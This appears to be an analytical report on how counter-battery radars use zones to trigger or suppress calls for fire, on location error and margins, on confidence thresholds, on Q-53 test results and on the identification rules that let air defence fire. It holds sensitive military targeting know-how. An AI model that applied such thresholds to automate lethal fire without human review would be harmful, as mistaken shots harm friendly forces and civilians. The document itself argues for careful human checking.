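The main public source is the U.S. Army's *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015), a manual for the units that run these radars. *Target Acquisition and IEW Systems*, an appendix to an earlier Army manual, has the same four zones in the same order of priority. Gonzalez (2024), in *Counterfire at the Corps and Division*, cites a 2021 revision of the 2015 manual with the same number and a new title, *Field Artillery Counterfire and Weapons Locating Radar Operations*. Gonzalez, an artillery major, still lists zone management among the tasks of counterfire, so zones have survived the revision. Details may have changed, so anyone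 reviewing a unit today should ask for the current text.

### The four types of zone

Three of the zones move a report up the queue, and the fourth blocks it. The critical friendly zone depends on where a shell will land, while the other three depend on where it was fired from.

A **critical friendly zone** protects a unit or place whose loss would seriously endanger the mission. Examples in the earlier appendix include helicopter landing zones, refuelling points and choke points on a route. When the computer predicts that a round will land in the zone, the radar sends a call for fire, which is a request to attack the weapon that fired the round. The message has priority 1 and goes to the fires cell, the staff section that coordinates artillery and other supporting fire. According to the U.S. Army, the radar sends the message automatically unless the radar operator overrides it, but the Army's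 description does not mention a waiting period for doing so.

This zone does not have to lie within the sector the radar searches, because the radar can calculate a landing point without observing it. But as the howitzer example showed, the radar predicts landing points less accurately than it locates guns. It may therefore place the landing point of a shell heading for the edge of the zone on the wrong side of the boundary, which is one reason to add a margin.

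A **call-for-fire zone** is the Army's form of launch zone. The staff draw it around known or suspected enemy gun positions, and it must lie within the radar's search sector. Any weapon that the radar locates there triggers a priority 2 call for fire, wherever its shell is going. The commander can raise chosen zones to priority 1.

An **artillery target intelligence zone** covers enemy territory that the commander wants to watch closely. A weapon firing from it triggers a target report, which is not a request to shoot. The report ranks below both kinds of call for fire and above detections outside all zones. The Army suggests this zone where the staff are unsure whether the enemy has guns, or where suspected guns are out of range of friendly artillery.

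The Army manual mentions an operator override only for the critical friendly zone. It also describes a temporary list that holds new targets until the operator stores or transmits them. That suggests a person releases at least some of the other reports, which would make them semi-automatic. A reviewer should ask to see which messages the radar sends when the operator does nothing.

A **censor zone** stops the radar from reporting any weapon that fires from it. Staff normally place one around friendly guns, because the angle at which the radar sees their shells can make the guns look hostile. This can happen when the front line is uneven or friendly units are in enemy territory. According to *Target Acquisition and IEW Systems*, the computer does not show these rounds to the operator either, so the operator has nothing to override.

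The censor zone is also the hardest to draw correctly. The U.S. Army describes it as a two-dimensional window above ground level that does not correspond to the grid on the surface, and says it must be used with extreme care. This suggests that the area the radar ignores may differ from the outline on the staff's map, so an officer who checks only the map could approve a censor zone without knowing what it covers.

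Priority 1 reflects the value of what the shell is about to hit, or the importance the commander gives to a launch zone. It does not mean that the radar is more certain of the gun's position or that the shot is safer.

### Four detections at a river crossing

Suppose four weapons fire while a brigade is crossing a river by a single bridge. The brigade's staff have drawn one zone of each type. A critical friendly zone covers the bridge, and a call-for-fire zone covers a wood on the far bank where the intelligence officer expects howitzers. An artillery target intelligence zone covers a valley beyond the range of the brigade's guns. A censor zone covers a friendly battery that has already crossed the river.

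| Weapon fires from | Shell or rocket will land | Message from the radar |
|---|---|---|
| A farm outside every zone | On the bridge | Call for fire, priority 1 |
| The wood | In an empty field | Call for fire, priority 2 |
| The valley | On a road outside every zone | Target report, no request for fire |
| The friendly battery's position | In enemy territory | None |

If the launcher in the valley fires at the bridge instead, the radar sends a call for fire with priority 1 because of where the round lands. The brigade's guns still cannot reach the valley, so the fires cell would have to find an aircraft or a longer-range weapon. If the gun at the farm fires into the empty field, the radar still reports it, but after the others.

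Drawing a launch zone largely settles in advance how the radar will respond to a shot from inside it. The shell fired from the wood harms nobody, yet the radar sends a request for fire on the gun. That makes sense in open battle, where the next shell may be better aimed. During a ceasefire, the same zone would turn one stray round into a request for return fire. A change in the political situation is therefore as good a reason to review the zones as a change in the front line.

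### Who draws a zone and who removes it

Under the U.S. Army's 2015 rules, subordinate units nominate some of the zones, and headquarters sets how many each unit may nominate. The intelligence officer recommends call-for-fire zones based on known and estimated enemy positions. The fire support officer, who advises a combat unit on artillery, nominates zones to the brigade commander, who approves them and sets their priority. In defence, the commander should name the assets that the mission cannot do without, and the artillery staff must ask if the commander has not done so.

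Targeting and counterfire officers turn the approved zones into coordinates. The fires cell sends the coordinates to the radar in a digital radar deployment order, which also sets the search sector and lists who receives the reports.

A zone can be approved before it becomes active. Staff link it to triggers in the plan. For example, a zone around a bridge might become active when the first company reaches the river and inactive when the last vehicle is across. The counterfire officer makes sure that each zone has both triggers, and the staff rehearse them with the rest of the operation. The fire support officer gives each zone an owner and checks the zones against every change of plan.

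These rules cover the whole life of a zone, but they spread the work over many people. The Army wants fixed responsibility for zone management, yet its manual assigns the technical part to the radar section chief in one list and to the platoon leader in another. The rules are weakest on retiring zones, because someone has to notice in the middle of a battle that the trigger event has happened, and then act on it. The guidance sets no standard time after which a zone lapses unless renewed.

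The radar accepts up to 1,000 zones, far more than a staff could keep current. If checking one zone against the latest positions took a minute, checking all 1,000 twice would take about 33 hours of work a day. A reviewer should ask how many zones are active, who is responsible for each one, and when that person last checked it.

Each zone must have three to six corner points, and a straight line outward from the radar should cross its boundary no more than twice, so the zone has only one near edge and one far edge in any direction. Zones may not intersect or touch. The Army does not explain why, but the ban prevents contradictory instructions. If a gun were in both a call-for-fire zone and a censor zone, the computer would have to both request fire on it and ignore it.

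Zones can conflict even when they don't overlap, because a shell can be fired from one zone and land in another. When a gun in a call-for-fire zone fires into a critical friendly zone, both zones trigger a request for fire and conflict only over its priority. When the gun is in a censor zone, the censor zone takes precedence and the radar sends nothing.

The ban on overlapping zones also causes a problem when a friendly battery fires from inside a base that the commander wants to protect. The staff cannot put a censor zone over the battery and a critical friendly zone over the whole base. They must either leave a gap in the protected area or do without the censor zone and sort out any false reports by hand.

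### What the fires cell checks

A zone automates the report, but people still decide whether to fire, because a call for fire is a request, not an order. The U.S. Army's *13R Fire Finder Radar Operator*, a page for soldiers training in that job, describes the usual sequence. The operator sends the radar's data to a fire direction centre for "clearance of fires", which means checking that a shot will not endanger friendly troops or aircraft. The centre then sends targeting data to the batteries. Gonzalez describes a counterfire headquarters that receives every detection and has full authority to decide whether anyone shoots.

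That division depends on how the unit is organised. Where the radar unit can order the guns to fire, the same zone leads to a shot without a fires cell in between. Even within the US Army, the amount of checking can vary. When a brigade keeps central control of its radars, the Army expects the staff to clear both the ground and the air before firing. If the brigade instead assigns a radar directly to a firing unit, the counterfire staff monitor the radar but do not control it. Units can shorten the path further with a quickfire channel, which may send detections straight from the radar to a battery's computer. The Army warns that clearance procedures must be in place for both faster arrangements.

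The manual's model drill for brigade counterfire is only an example, and units may adapt it. An official who wants to know what happens between the request and the shot therefore needs the unit's own procedures, and preferably its logs. The share of requests that the fires cell refused would be especially useful. If the cell refused none out of several hundred, either the radar and the zones were remarkably good or people were approving requests without properly considering them.

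Much of the decision may already have been made when the request arrives. The staff match targets to weapons with an attack guidance matrix, a table approved in advance that sets out which targets to attack, when and how. If a zone triggered the request and the matrix determines the response, the main question left for a person is whether friendly forces are in the way. A reviewer should find out who separately checks whether civilians live next to the gun.

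Preparation can also shorten the clearance. Gonzalez wants planners to settle boundaries and airspace beforehand so that few shots need special coordination. The fire support coordination line is a line on the map beyond which ground forces must coordinate their fire with other affected commanders, usually those responsible for aircraft. As one measure, Gonzalez would place it on the division's forward boundary, which would leave the division freer to fire within its own area.

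Clearing fire in advance saves time when time is shortest, and counterfire probably could not work without some of it. But like the zones, it relies on checking the map beforehand instead of checking each shot. If the zone and the clearance both rest on yesterday's plan, both may be wrong about a unit that moved overnight without telling the staff. A useful check needs newer or independent information. The U.S. Army mentions one such source, drones that can confirm or refute a radar detection, though only if one is close enough to look before the gun leaves.

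### Zones that outlive their purpose

A vehicle column moving at 20 kilometres an hour crosses a zone two kilometres wide in six minutes. If the critical friendly zone stays at the bridge after the column has passed, shells aimed at the column a few kilometres further on no longer trigger a priority 1 message, while shells that hit the empty bridge still do. The radar is working correctly in both cases, but the staff may trust it more than they should because urgent messages keep arriving.

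An outdated call-for-fire zone can endanger friendly troops. Suppose the brigade captures the wood and moves one of its own batteries in. If the radar detects the battery's fire at an angle that makes it look hostile, the radar sends a request for fire on the battery. The fires cell can still refuse if its map shows the battery's new position. If the request goes through a quickfire channel to another battery, the soldiers there also need to know that position.

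An outdated censor zone can block reports of hostile fire without giving anyone the chance to refuse. Suppose the friendly battery on the far bank leaves at noon, but its censor zone stays in place. At one o'clock, a hostile mortar begins to shell the bridge from the same field. The radar sends no message, even though the bridge lies in a critical friendly zone. The U.S. Army warns explicitly that the radar ignores everything from a censor zone, including fire at a protected unit.

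A wrong request is a false alarm that can still be caught, because it reaches people who may know better. If a zone suppresses a report, the result is a missed attack that the troops under fire notice but the operator and the fires cell do not. The Army has its staff combine radar data with shelling reports from units on the ground, which can reveal this error. Whenever a unit reports incoming fire and the radar has no matching detection, someone should check the censor zones before assuming that the radar missed the shell.

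An armed force can also avoid some censor zones by letting the radar report friendly guns and having the fires cell discard those reports after checking them against its list of friendly positions. This adds work and brings back the risk of firing on a friendly battery if the list is wrong, but a mistake leaves a record that someone can find. The extra work is small for a battery that fires a few rounds a day. If a battery fires hundreds, the reports of its fire might make hostile guns hard to spot, and a censor zone with an owner and a short time limit is easier to justify.

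### Repeat detections that the radar merges or drops

Radars can also withhold detections without a censor zone. The U.S. Army describes two functions that do this. The first, location averaging, switches on automatically with the radar's operating program. If a newly located weapon is within 200 metres of one already in permanent storage, the computer updates the stored position with the average of the two and removes the new entry from the temporary list.

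Several shells from one gun give slightly different positions, and an operator does not need a separate entry for each. Merging the repeats also prevents some missed detections, because when the temporary list is full, the radar loses all further targets until space becomes free.

Averaging can also combine separate weapons. If two guns stand 150 metres apart, a simple average puts a single weapon halfway between them, 75 metres from each. The staff then count one gun instead of two and may aim at the ground between them. The Army allows operators to switch averaging off when they need to tell neighbouring weapons apart.

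The second function, auto censoring, discards detections. The Army intends it for periods of heavy fire, when the radar is locating more than ten targets a minute. The operator sets a limit of 2 to 16 tracks for a known location. Once the radar reaches that limit, it drops any new track that begins within 500 metres of the location. The Army advises a lower limit when enemy fire is heavier. It also advises using the function with care, because the radar will ignore real detections.

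With a limit of four, for example, the radar records four shells from a known gun and drops the fifth. If a second gun opens fire 400 metres away, the radar drops its shells too, although nobody has located that gun. The circle around each known gun covers about 0.8 square kilometres, roughly six times the area that location averaging uses. The function saves capacity for guns in new places, but it misses new guns near known ones when the enemy is most likely to have several guns close together.

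Whether dropping these tracks is acceptable depends on what the report is for. A fifth shell from a known gun adds little for return fire, since the battery already has the gun's position, but it matters for a warning because the gun may have changed its aim. It is unclear from the Army's description of auto censoring whether a dropped track can still produce a message when the shell is heading for a critical friendly zone, so a unit that uses the function should test this.

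By 2015 the U.S. Army was already describing command systems as a better place than the radar to sort reports. Newer command systems can merge and compare tracks from several radars after receiving them, so each radar can report everything it detects, including doubtful targets, and leave the sorting to headquarters. If headquarters keeps the original reports, an analyst who suspects that the software has treated two guns as one can go back and separate them, which is impossible if the radar has already dropped one of the tracks.

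## Setting accuracy and confidence thresholds

A computer compares the radar's estimate of a gun's position with a zone's boundary, and that estimate may be off by 50 or 100 metres. The radar may also have mistaken an aircraft for a shell, in which case there is no gun. Anyone who lets a zone trigger a report or a shot therefore has to decide how accurately the radar must locate the weapon and how likely it must be that the threat is real.

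### How far off a location can be

Target location error is the distance between a weapon's true position and the position the radar reports. It varies from shot to shot, so armed forces usually summarise it as the circular error probable, the radius within which half of the errors fall. A radar with a circular error probable of 50 metres places half of the guns within 50 metres of their true positions.

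How much further depends on how the errors spread. The usual assumption is that the north-south and east-west errors are independent, centre on zero, and follow the bell-shaped normal curve with the same standard deviation, s. The probability that the total error is smaller than a radius r is then

P(error < r) = 1 − exp(−r² / 2s²)

This probability reaches 50 per cent at r = 1.18s and 90 per cent at r = 2.15s, so the 90 per cent radius is 1.82 times the 50 per cent radius. If the median error is 50 metres, one location in ten is off by more than 91 metres, and one in a hundred by more than 129 metres.

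The U.S. Army manual has separate tables of 50 and 90 per cent errors for the older Firefinder radars, the AN/TPQ-36 and AN/TPQ-37. A reviewer should ask for both figures for any radar. If the 90 per cent error is three or four times the 50 per cent error, the radar sometimes makes far larger errors than a normal distribution predicts, and the calculations below are too optimistic.

### Margins at the edge of a zone

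Suppose a radar with a median error of 50 metres, and so a standard deviation of 42 metres on each axis, plots a gun 50 metres inside the straight boundary of a call-for-fire zone. Only the error at right angles to the boundary affects whether the gun is inside. The gun is outside if the radar has placed it more than 50 metres, or 1.18 standard deviations, too far in. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of this is 12 per cent, so the probability that the gun is inside is about 88 per cent. That probability is about 99 per cent if the radar plots the gun 100 metres inside the boundary, and 50 per cent if it plots the gun on the boundary.

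The same calculation gives the margin that a staff would need for a chosen level of certainty.

| Median error | 90% radius | Distance inside for 95% certainty | Distance inside for 99% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 55 m | 42 m | 59 m |
| 50 m | 91 m | 70 m | 99 m |
| 90 m | 164 m | 126 m | 178 m |
| 200 m | 365 m | 279 m | 395 m |

These figures also assume that the gun was equally likely to be on either side of the line before the radar detected it, which is often untrue. Suppose the boundary follows a ceasefire line, and guns are ten times as common just outside the zone as just inside it. A gun that the radar plots 50 metres inside then has only a 42 per cent probability of actually being inside. If guns are ten times as common just inside, the probability is 99 per cent.

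The shape of the errors also affects the chance that a gun is inside the boundary. Standard deviations of 65 metres on one axis and 22 on the other also give a median error of about 50 metres. A gun plotted 50 metres inside then has a 78 per cent chance of being inside if the boundary lies across the longer axis, and a 99 per cent chance if it lies across the shorter one. With equal errors on both axes, the chance is also 78 per cent near a square corner, where the gun could be outside either of two boundaries 50 metres away.

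A constant error does more harm than a random one. In the howitzer example, assuming flat ground shifted the estimated firing point by about 150 metres, more than the 99 per cent margin for a median error of 50 metres. Averaging the locations from four shells halves the random error but does not reduce a constant error. Staff should therefore correct the terrain data and the radar's surveyed position before relying on a margin.

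The margin should run inward or outward depending on the zone's purpose. For a zone that triggers return fire, the staff can require the plotted point to lie at least 100 metres inside. This prevents most mistaken requests but also loses some correct ones, since a gun that is actually 50 metres inside would trigger the zone only 12 per cent of the time. A wood 400 metres square would shrink to an effective 200 metres square, a quarter of its area. Around a protected unit, the margin should run outward, so that a shell heading for the edge still triggers a message even if the radar predicts a near miss.

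A censor zone must extend beyond the battery position to cover friendly guns that the radar plots slightly outside it. But adding a 100-metre margin on every side of a position 500 metres square nearly doubles the area in which the radar reports nothing, so better accuracy is more useful here than a wider zone.

### Thresholds inside the radar

The radar applies its own thresholds before it calculates a location. According to the U.S. Army, the older Firefinder radars predict where an object will be next and send a beam there. The detection counts towards the location only if all four parts of the beam pick up the object. The object must also be within 75 metres of the predicted range and, on the AN/TPQ-36, within 20 mils (1.1 degrees) of the predicted horizontal direction, which is about 200 metres to either side at a range of 10 kilometres.

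The AN/TPQ-36 calculates the gun's position after 3 to 15 such detections. The AN/TPQ-37, which has a longer range, needs 5 to 12 for distances below 30 kilometres and at least 15 beyond that. Tracking takes 3 to 5 seconds on the AN/TPQ-36 and 5 to 8 on the AN/TPQ-37. Stricter settings would give fewer bad locations, but the radars would miss more shells and leave less time for a human check.

### When the probability is high enough to act

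Let p be the probability that a threat is real. Acting on a false alarm costs F, and failing to act on a real threat costs M. Acting is a mistake only if there is no threat, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. The expected cost of doing nothing is pM. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F / (F + M)

For a siren, a false alarm does far less harm than a missed attack. If a commander judges a miss to be 99 times as bad, the siren should sound whenever the probability of a real attack exceeds 1 per cent. For return fire, a mistaken shot may do more harm than leaving a hostile gun in action for a few more minutes. If the commander judges the mistaken shot to be 19 times as bad, the guns should fire only when the probability exceeds 95 per cent. With these thresholds, a probability of 60 per cent should trigger the siren but not return fire.

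M includes only the harm that the action would prevent. If half of the hostile guns have left before return fire arrives, M is half as large and the threshold in this example rises from 95 to 97 per cent. Too many false alarms eventually teach people to ignore a siren. Sounding it then prevents little harm, which weakens the case for doing so on slight evidence.

M also depends on what is at risk. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports a proposal by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses that armed forces should accept more risk to unmanned systems, which could then wait or move closer to identify a threat before firing. If mistakenly shooting down a friendly aircraft does as much harm as failing to stop a missile aimed at a crewed battery, the battery's threshold is 50 per cent. If the battery has no crew and its loss is only a tenth as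 bad, the threshold rises to 91 per cent.

Nobody can measure F (the harm of a mistaken shot) and M (the harm of failing to fire at a real threat) on a common scale. Their ratio is a moral and political judgment that a commander or government should make openly. A reviewer can infer this ratio from an existing confidence threshold p, because F/M = p/(1 − p). A unit that fires automatically at 50 per cent confidence is treating the two harms as equal, whether or not anyone decided that.

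The formula compares acting now with not acting, but in practice an operator can often wait a few seconds for better evidence while the action is still useful. Also, p must be the probability that all the conditions for the action to be right are met. If a detection has a 95 per cent probability of being genuine and the gun has a 99 per cent probability of being inside the zone, the probability of both is about 94 per cent, provided the two are independent. That is just below the 95 per cent threshold, and it does not yet account for the possibility that the gun is friendly.

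### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

As in the earlier example of 10 hostile shells among 10,000 harmless objects, p can be low even if the software rarely makes a mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed how the Patriot air and missile defence system performed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

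If the software recognises all nine missiles and wrongly declares a threat on 0.1 per cent of the friendly sorties, it declares 50 threats. Of these, 41 are friendly aircraft, so only 18 per cent are real. The error rate is hypothetical, not a measurement of Patriot, and the table shows how the result changes with it.

| Error rate per friendly sortie | False threats | Share of declared threats that are real |
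|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 69% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 96% |

A probability of 18 per cent would be more than enough to sound the siren in the example above, but far too low to justify firing. For nine out of ten declared threats to be real, the software could make only one error in the whole campaign, a rate of about 0.0024 per cent. The batteries in fact fired at two coalition aircraft, or 0.005 per cent of sorties, but that figure reflects the crews and their procedures as well as the software.

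If there had been 900 missiles instead of nine, and the software had the same 0.1 per cent error rate, about 96 per cent of the threats it declared would have been real. Brookings points out that the batteries went to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. The Defense Science Board found that their largely automatic operation would have suited such attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. A threshold can therefore become wrong because the enemy fires less than planners expected, even if the software works as well as before.

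Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the batteries did not fire at six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. If the software had to recognise those too, there were 15 real missiles, and the share rises from 18 to 27 per cent.

The number of sorties matters more. There were about 60 Patriot fire units, and several could observe the same aircraft, so the Defense Science Board estimated millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. An error rate of 0.1 per cent per observation would give 1,000 errors per million, although many would involve the same aircraft. Anyone who quotes an error rate should say whether it is per sortie, track, observation or hour.

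Independent evidence can considerably raise the share of identified threats that are real. Suppose a second check confirms 99 per cent of the missiles and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the 41 misidentified aircraft. That leaves about nine missiles and two aircraft, so 81 per cent of the confirmed threats are real. If the second check relied on the same track as the first, it might confirm nearly all of the 41 aircraft.

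### What tests of the Q-53 found

The US Army's AN/TPQ-53, or Q-53, which replaced its Firefinder radars, is one of the few counter-battery radars with detailed public test results. The results come from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that independently assesses weapons tests.

In the first operational test, in April and May 2014, soldiers operated four Q-53 radars at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar System* reports that the radar met its accuracy requirements for shells, mortar bombs and rockets fired singly. A purchaser who looked only at location error would therefore have approved it, but DOT&E judged it not operationally effective, partly because it reported so many false targets, meaning weapons that it located although nobody was firing.

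The Army changed the software and repeated the test in June 2015. DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) describes how two five-soldier crews operated two radars for 500 hours, day and night, moving between sites while gun crews fired 1,542 projectiles. A third radar spent part of the test near the Marine Corps air station at Yuma, to see whether it would mistake aircraft for shells.

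The accuracy requirement limits the median error, and the limit depends on distance. When the radar watches a 90-degree sector, the limit is 30 metres or 0.3 per cent of the range, presumably whichever is larger, which would be 90 metres for a gun 30 kilometres away. When the antenna rotates to cover all directions, the limit for artillery and rockets is 75 metres or 1 per cent of the range, which is 200 metres at 20 kilometres. A radar that meets this 200-metre limit could still place one gun in ten more than 365 metres from its true position if its errors follow the normal curve. Using the same 100-metre margin for every mode and range would be far safer in some cases than in others.

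The Q-53 met the requirement in all conditions except when artillery fired in volleys while the radar was in a 90-degree mode. These results cover only projectiles that the radar detected, and it detected some kinds of fire much less often than the required 85 per cent, so a small median error does not show that it misses few attacks. DOT&E also found that the radar predicted landing points less accurately for rockets than for shells and mortar bombs. It considered landing-point accuracy less critical because a general location is enough to warn people and set priorities. That is reasonable for a whole base, but less so for a small critical friendly zone with a tight boundary.

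The Army allowed one false target per 12 hours of operation. The table compares the two tests with the results near the air station.

| Search mode | 2014 test | 2015 test | 2015, near the air station |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90 degrees, normal | 20.6 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 90 degrees, short range | 32.3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The new software made a large difference, but the short-range mode still failed. One radar in that mode reported 23 false targets in 1.8 hours, and nobody established why. Leaving out this burst lowers the average only to 3.6. The Army was planning to relax the limit to one false target per 6 hours, but the short-range mode would have exceeded that limit too.

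In the normal mode, the false-alarm rate near the air station was about nine times the rate elsewhere. DOT&E attributed this to probable activity at the station in its annual summary, but stated in its full report that the data did not allow it to match false targets with aircraft. Even if the cause is uncertain, the difference is large enough that a false-alarm rate measured in open desert is weak evidence of the rate at a base beside a runway.

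The zero in the table is compatible with a false-target rate above the Army's limit, because the radar spent only 11 hours in that mode near the station. A radar with a true rate of 1.8 false targets per 12 hours would still have a one-in-five chance of reporting none in that time. (DOT&E gives the upper bound as 1.8 in its table and 0.9 in its text, but only 1.8 fits 11 hours.)

Whether these rates are tolerable again depends on how often real attacks happen. Suppose hostile guns fire ten times a day and the radar detects 85 per cent of the shots. In the normal mode, with 1.4 false targets a day, 86 per cent of the radar's reports are real. In the short-range mode, with 13 false targets a day, only 39 per cent are real. If the guns fire once a week, these figures fall to 8 and 1 per cent. A report with an 8 per cent chance of being real might still justify sounding a siren, but it does not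 justify firing.

Operators could not tell the Q-53 radar's false targets from real ones, so a person at the screen cannot filter them out. DOT&E warned that false targets could lead units to fire at places with no enemy and to lose trust in the radar. The warning system that receives the Q-53's data reduces the effect of false targets by requiring at least two sensors to detect an attack, though DOT&E thought that a rate as high as 32 false targets per 12 hours would still strain that system.

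Suppose two sensors each produced 32 false targets per 12 hours at random moments, and the system sounded an alarm only if they reported within 10 seconds of each other. The system would produce about one false alarm a day, compared with 64 from a single sensor. Requiring the two locations to match would reduce the number further. But an aircraft that both sensors mistook for an attack would still cause a false alarm, and the system would detect fewer real attacks. If each sensor independently detects 85 per cent of shells, both detect only 72 per cent.

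The 2015 test also shows how a default setting can make a classifier look better than it is. The radar had to label each projectile as a mortar bomb, an artillery shell or a rocket, and it chose "mortar" unless it received information suggesting otherwise. It labelled every singly fired mortar bomb correctly, but it often labelled shells and rockets as mortar bombs too. The perfect score on mortar bombs does not measure how often a "mortar" label is right, which an officer who sees that label needs to know. DOT&E noted that wrong labels can lead to ineffective or wasteful return fire.

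The soldiers in this test had recently completed 160 hours of training, and the crews fired from positions chosen in advance. DOT&E left out of its performance analysis a period when the two radars operated on similar frequencies and could have interfered with each other. Leaving it out is a fair way to measure the radar itself, but a unit in the field will make such mistakes, so its results may be worse. The test did not cover tropical conditions or two of the weapons the radar was meant to detect.

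Later public results are less detailed. The Department of Defense's *AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* (2019), a progress report on the programme, marks the accuracy requirements as met without giving measured errors, and its list of performance characteristics has no entry for false targets. In 2021 the Army used civilian operators to test a longer-range version. DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* reports that preliminary results were better than in 2015, but that the office could not yet evaluate whether this version was operationally effective.

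### When the threshold is a confidence score

Engineers can state the Firefinder thresholds in metres and degrees. Software trained on many recorded objects with known labels instead gives each new object a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it resembles, for example, a missile. An armed force can set a threshold on that score, but the score is not necessarily the probability p in the cost formula.

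In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, was seeking software of this kind to combine radar, satellite and other data on space and missile threats. According to Military Times, the software should produce "actionable, confidence-scored alerts" for workflows with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or full automation. It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two.

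These workflows need different thresholds even if they use the same score. An alert that only prompts an analyst to look at a track has a small F, so a low score is enough. An automatic order to another machine may have a large F. The Military Times article says companies should show gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems, but it does not mention any test of what the scores mean.

That test is called calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if 90 per cent of the alerts it scores at 0.9 are real, 60 per cent of those it scores at 0.6 are real, and so on. A reviewer can check this by sorting past alerts into score bands, as in this invented example.

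| Average score in the band | Alerts | Real threats | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 84 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 65 | 65% |

The classifier in the table is overconfident. Alerts with higher scores are more often real, so the scores would help an analyst decide which alerts to look at first. But if a commander authorised automatic action at a score of 0.95, believing that 95 per cent of such alerts were real, about a third of the alerts acted on would be false. The developers can use data like these to correct the scores, so that the system displays 0.65 instead of 0.95. In this example, no alert would then reach a 95 per cent threshold, so the system should not act alone.

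A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. In Iraq in 2003, software that gave every object a score of 0.0002 would have been almost perfectly calibrated, because about that share of the objects were missiles, but it would never have identified one. A reviewer therefore also needs to know how many attacks the system misses at the chosen threshold.

Calibration can also fail when a system moves from training to use. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of threats and harmless objects, because a classifier learns little about missiles from data that contain almost none. Suppose a score of 0.99 is correct for such a balanced set, so the odds that an object is a missile are 99 to 1. With nine missiles among 41,000 sorties, those odds have to be multiplied by 9/41,000, and an object displayed with a score of 0.99 has only about a 2 per cent probability of being a missile.

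Staff can correct for this if they have a reasonable estimate of how common attacks are. But the correction assumes that missiles and aircraft produce the same kind of sensor readings as they did in the training data. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited samples developers use to build and verify autonomous systems. The air-station results for the Q-53 suggest how much a change of surroundings can affect a system, whether or not it learns from data.

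Objects of a new type are even harder to classify. If a classifier is trained only on missiles and aircraft, and its two scores must add up to 1, it cannot give a flock of birds low scores in both categories and may give it a missile score of 0.95. Developers can add a separate test for objects that resemble nothing in the training data and have the system refer these to a person or withhold automatic fire. Such tests also make errors, so a high score should never be the only condition for an irreversible action.

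Very high confidence is also hard to prove. If a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate per friendly sortie is below the 0.0024 per cent from the Iraq example, testers would need about 123,000 sorties without an error, three times as many as coalition aircraft flew in those 30 days. Testers can simulate that many sorties, but only with the kinds of flights and faults the simulator's programmers thought to include.

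## Writing the rules that let an air defence system fire

Before firing automatically, an air defence system checks six main conditions in addition to how strongly an object resembles a missile. The system must be in a mode that allows automatic fire, and standing orders must permit a shot at that kind of target. The track must have the right identity, and the object must be in airspace where the battery may shoot. If the object is a rocket, shell or ballistic missile, its predicted impact should lie in a defended area. An interceptor launched now must also have a useful chance of hitting it. Not every system uses all six conditions, but all the conditions a system uses must normally hold at once.

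One wrong "no" is therefore enough to prevent a shot at a real missile. If each of the six conditions correctly comes out as "yes" in 98 per cent of real attacks, and the errors are independent, the system fires in only 89 per cent of them. Yet the six conditions protect a friendly aircraft less than their number suggests. An aircraft flying past a battery in automatic mode probably meets three of them, because the mode is already set and the aircraft is likely to be within reach and in the permitted airspace. Only the conditions it fails to meet can prevent a shot, and there may be just one of these.

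### Operating mode and weapons control status

The operating mode is a setting on the machine, while the weapons control status is a commander's order about when units may fire. The U.S. Army (2020) lists three statuses in its manual on air and missile defence. Under *weapons hold*, units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Units may therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

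Even weapons hold depends on correct identification, because it still allows the crew to fire in self-defence. If the system mislabels an aircraft as a missile coming towards the battery, the crew may fire under any of the three statuses.

The commander responsible for air defence across the theatre, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares the status for a particular area and time. It can differ between weapons, parts of the airspace and types of aircraft, so a battery might be free to fire at drones but under weapons hold for helicopters. The Army manual does not specify whether the software or the crew enforces the status. If the crew does, a commander could change the status from free to tight and a battery's computer could keep firing under the old rule until the crew changed its settings.

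A separate set of terms describes how much a battery depends on its headquarters. Under centralised control, headquarters must authorise each engagement, which is the safest arrangement for friendly aircraft. Under decentralised control, headquarters monitors the battery and steps in only when necessary. These are the consent and veto arrangements applied between two groups of people. The third term, "autonomous operations", is misleading because it means that a battery has lost all communication with higher headquarters, not that its computer fires by itself. The battery's commander then follows the last orders received, so a battery that lost contact under weapons free could still be following that status hours after everyone else had returned to weapons tight.

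The manual takes many of these definitions from joint doctrine that has since changed. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* dates the newer joint publication to April 2023, so anyone checking a current order should use that publication.

### How a track becomes hostile

Identification rules determine what evidence is enough to call a track friendly, neutral or hostile. The U.S. Army distinguishes two methods. Positive identification uses observed characteristics, such as an object's appearance, its electronic emissions or its reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer. Procedural identification relies on agreed rules about who flies where, when and at what height. Under such a rule, an aircraft that keeps to a reserved corridor at the agreed time counts as friendly, even if nobody has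 seen it. Units generally combine the two methods.

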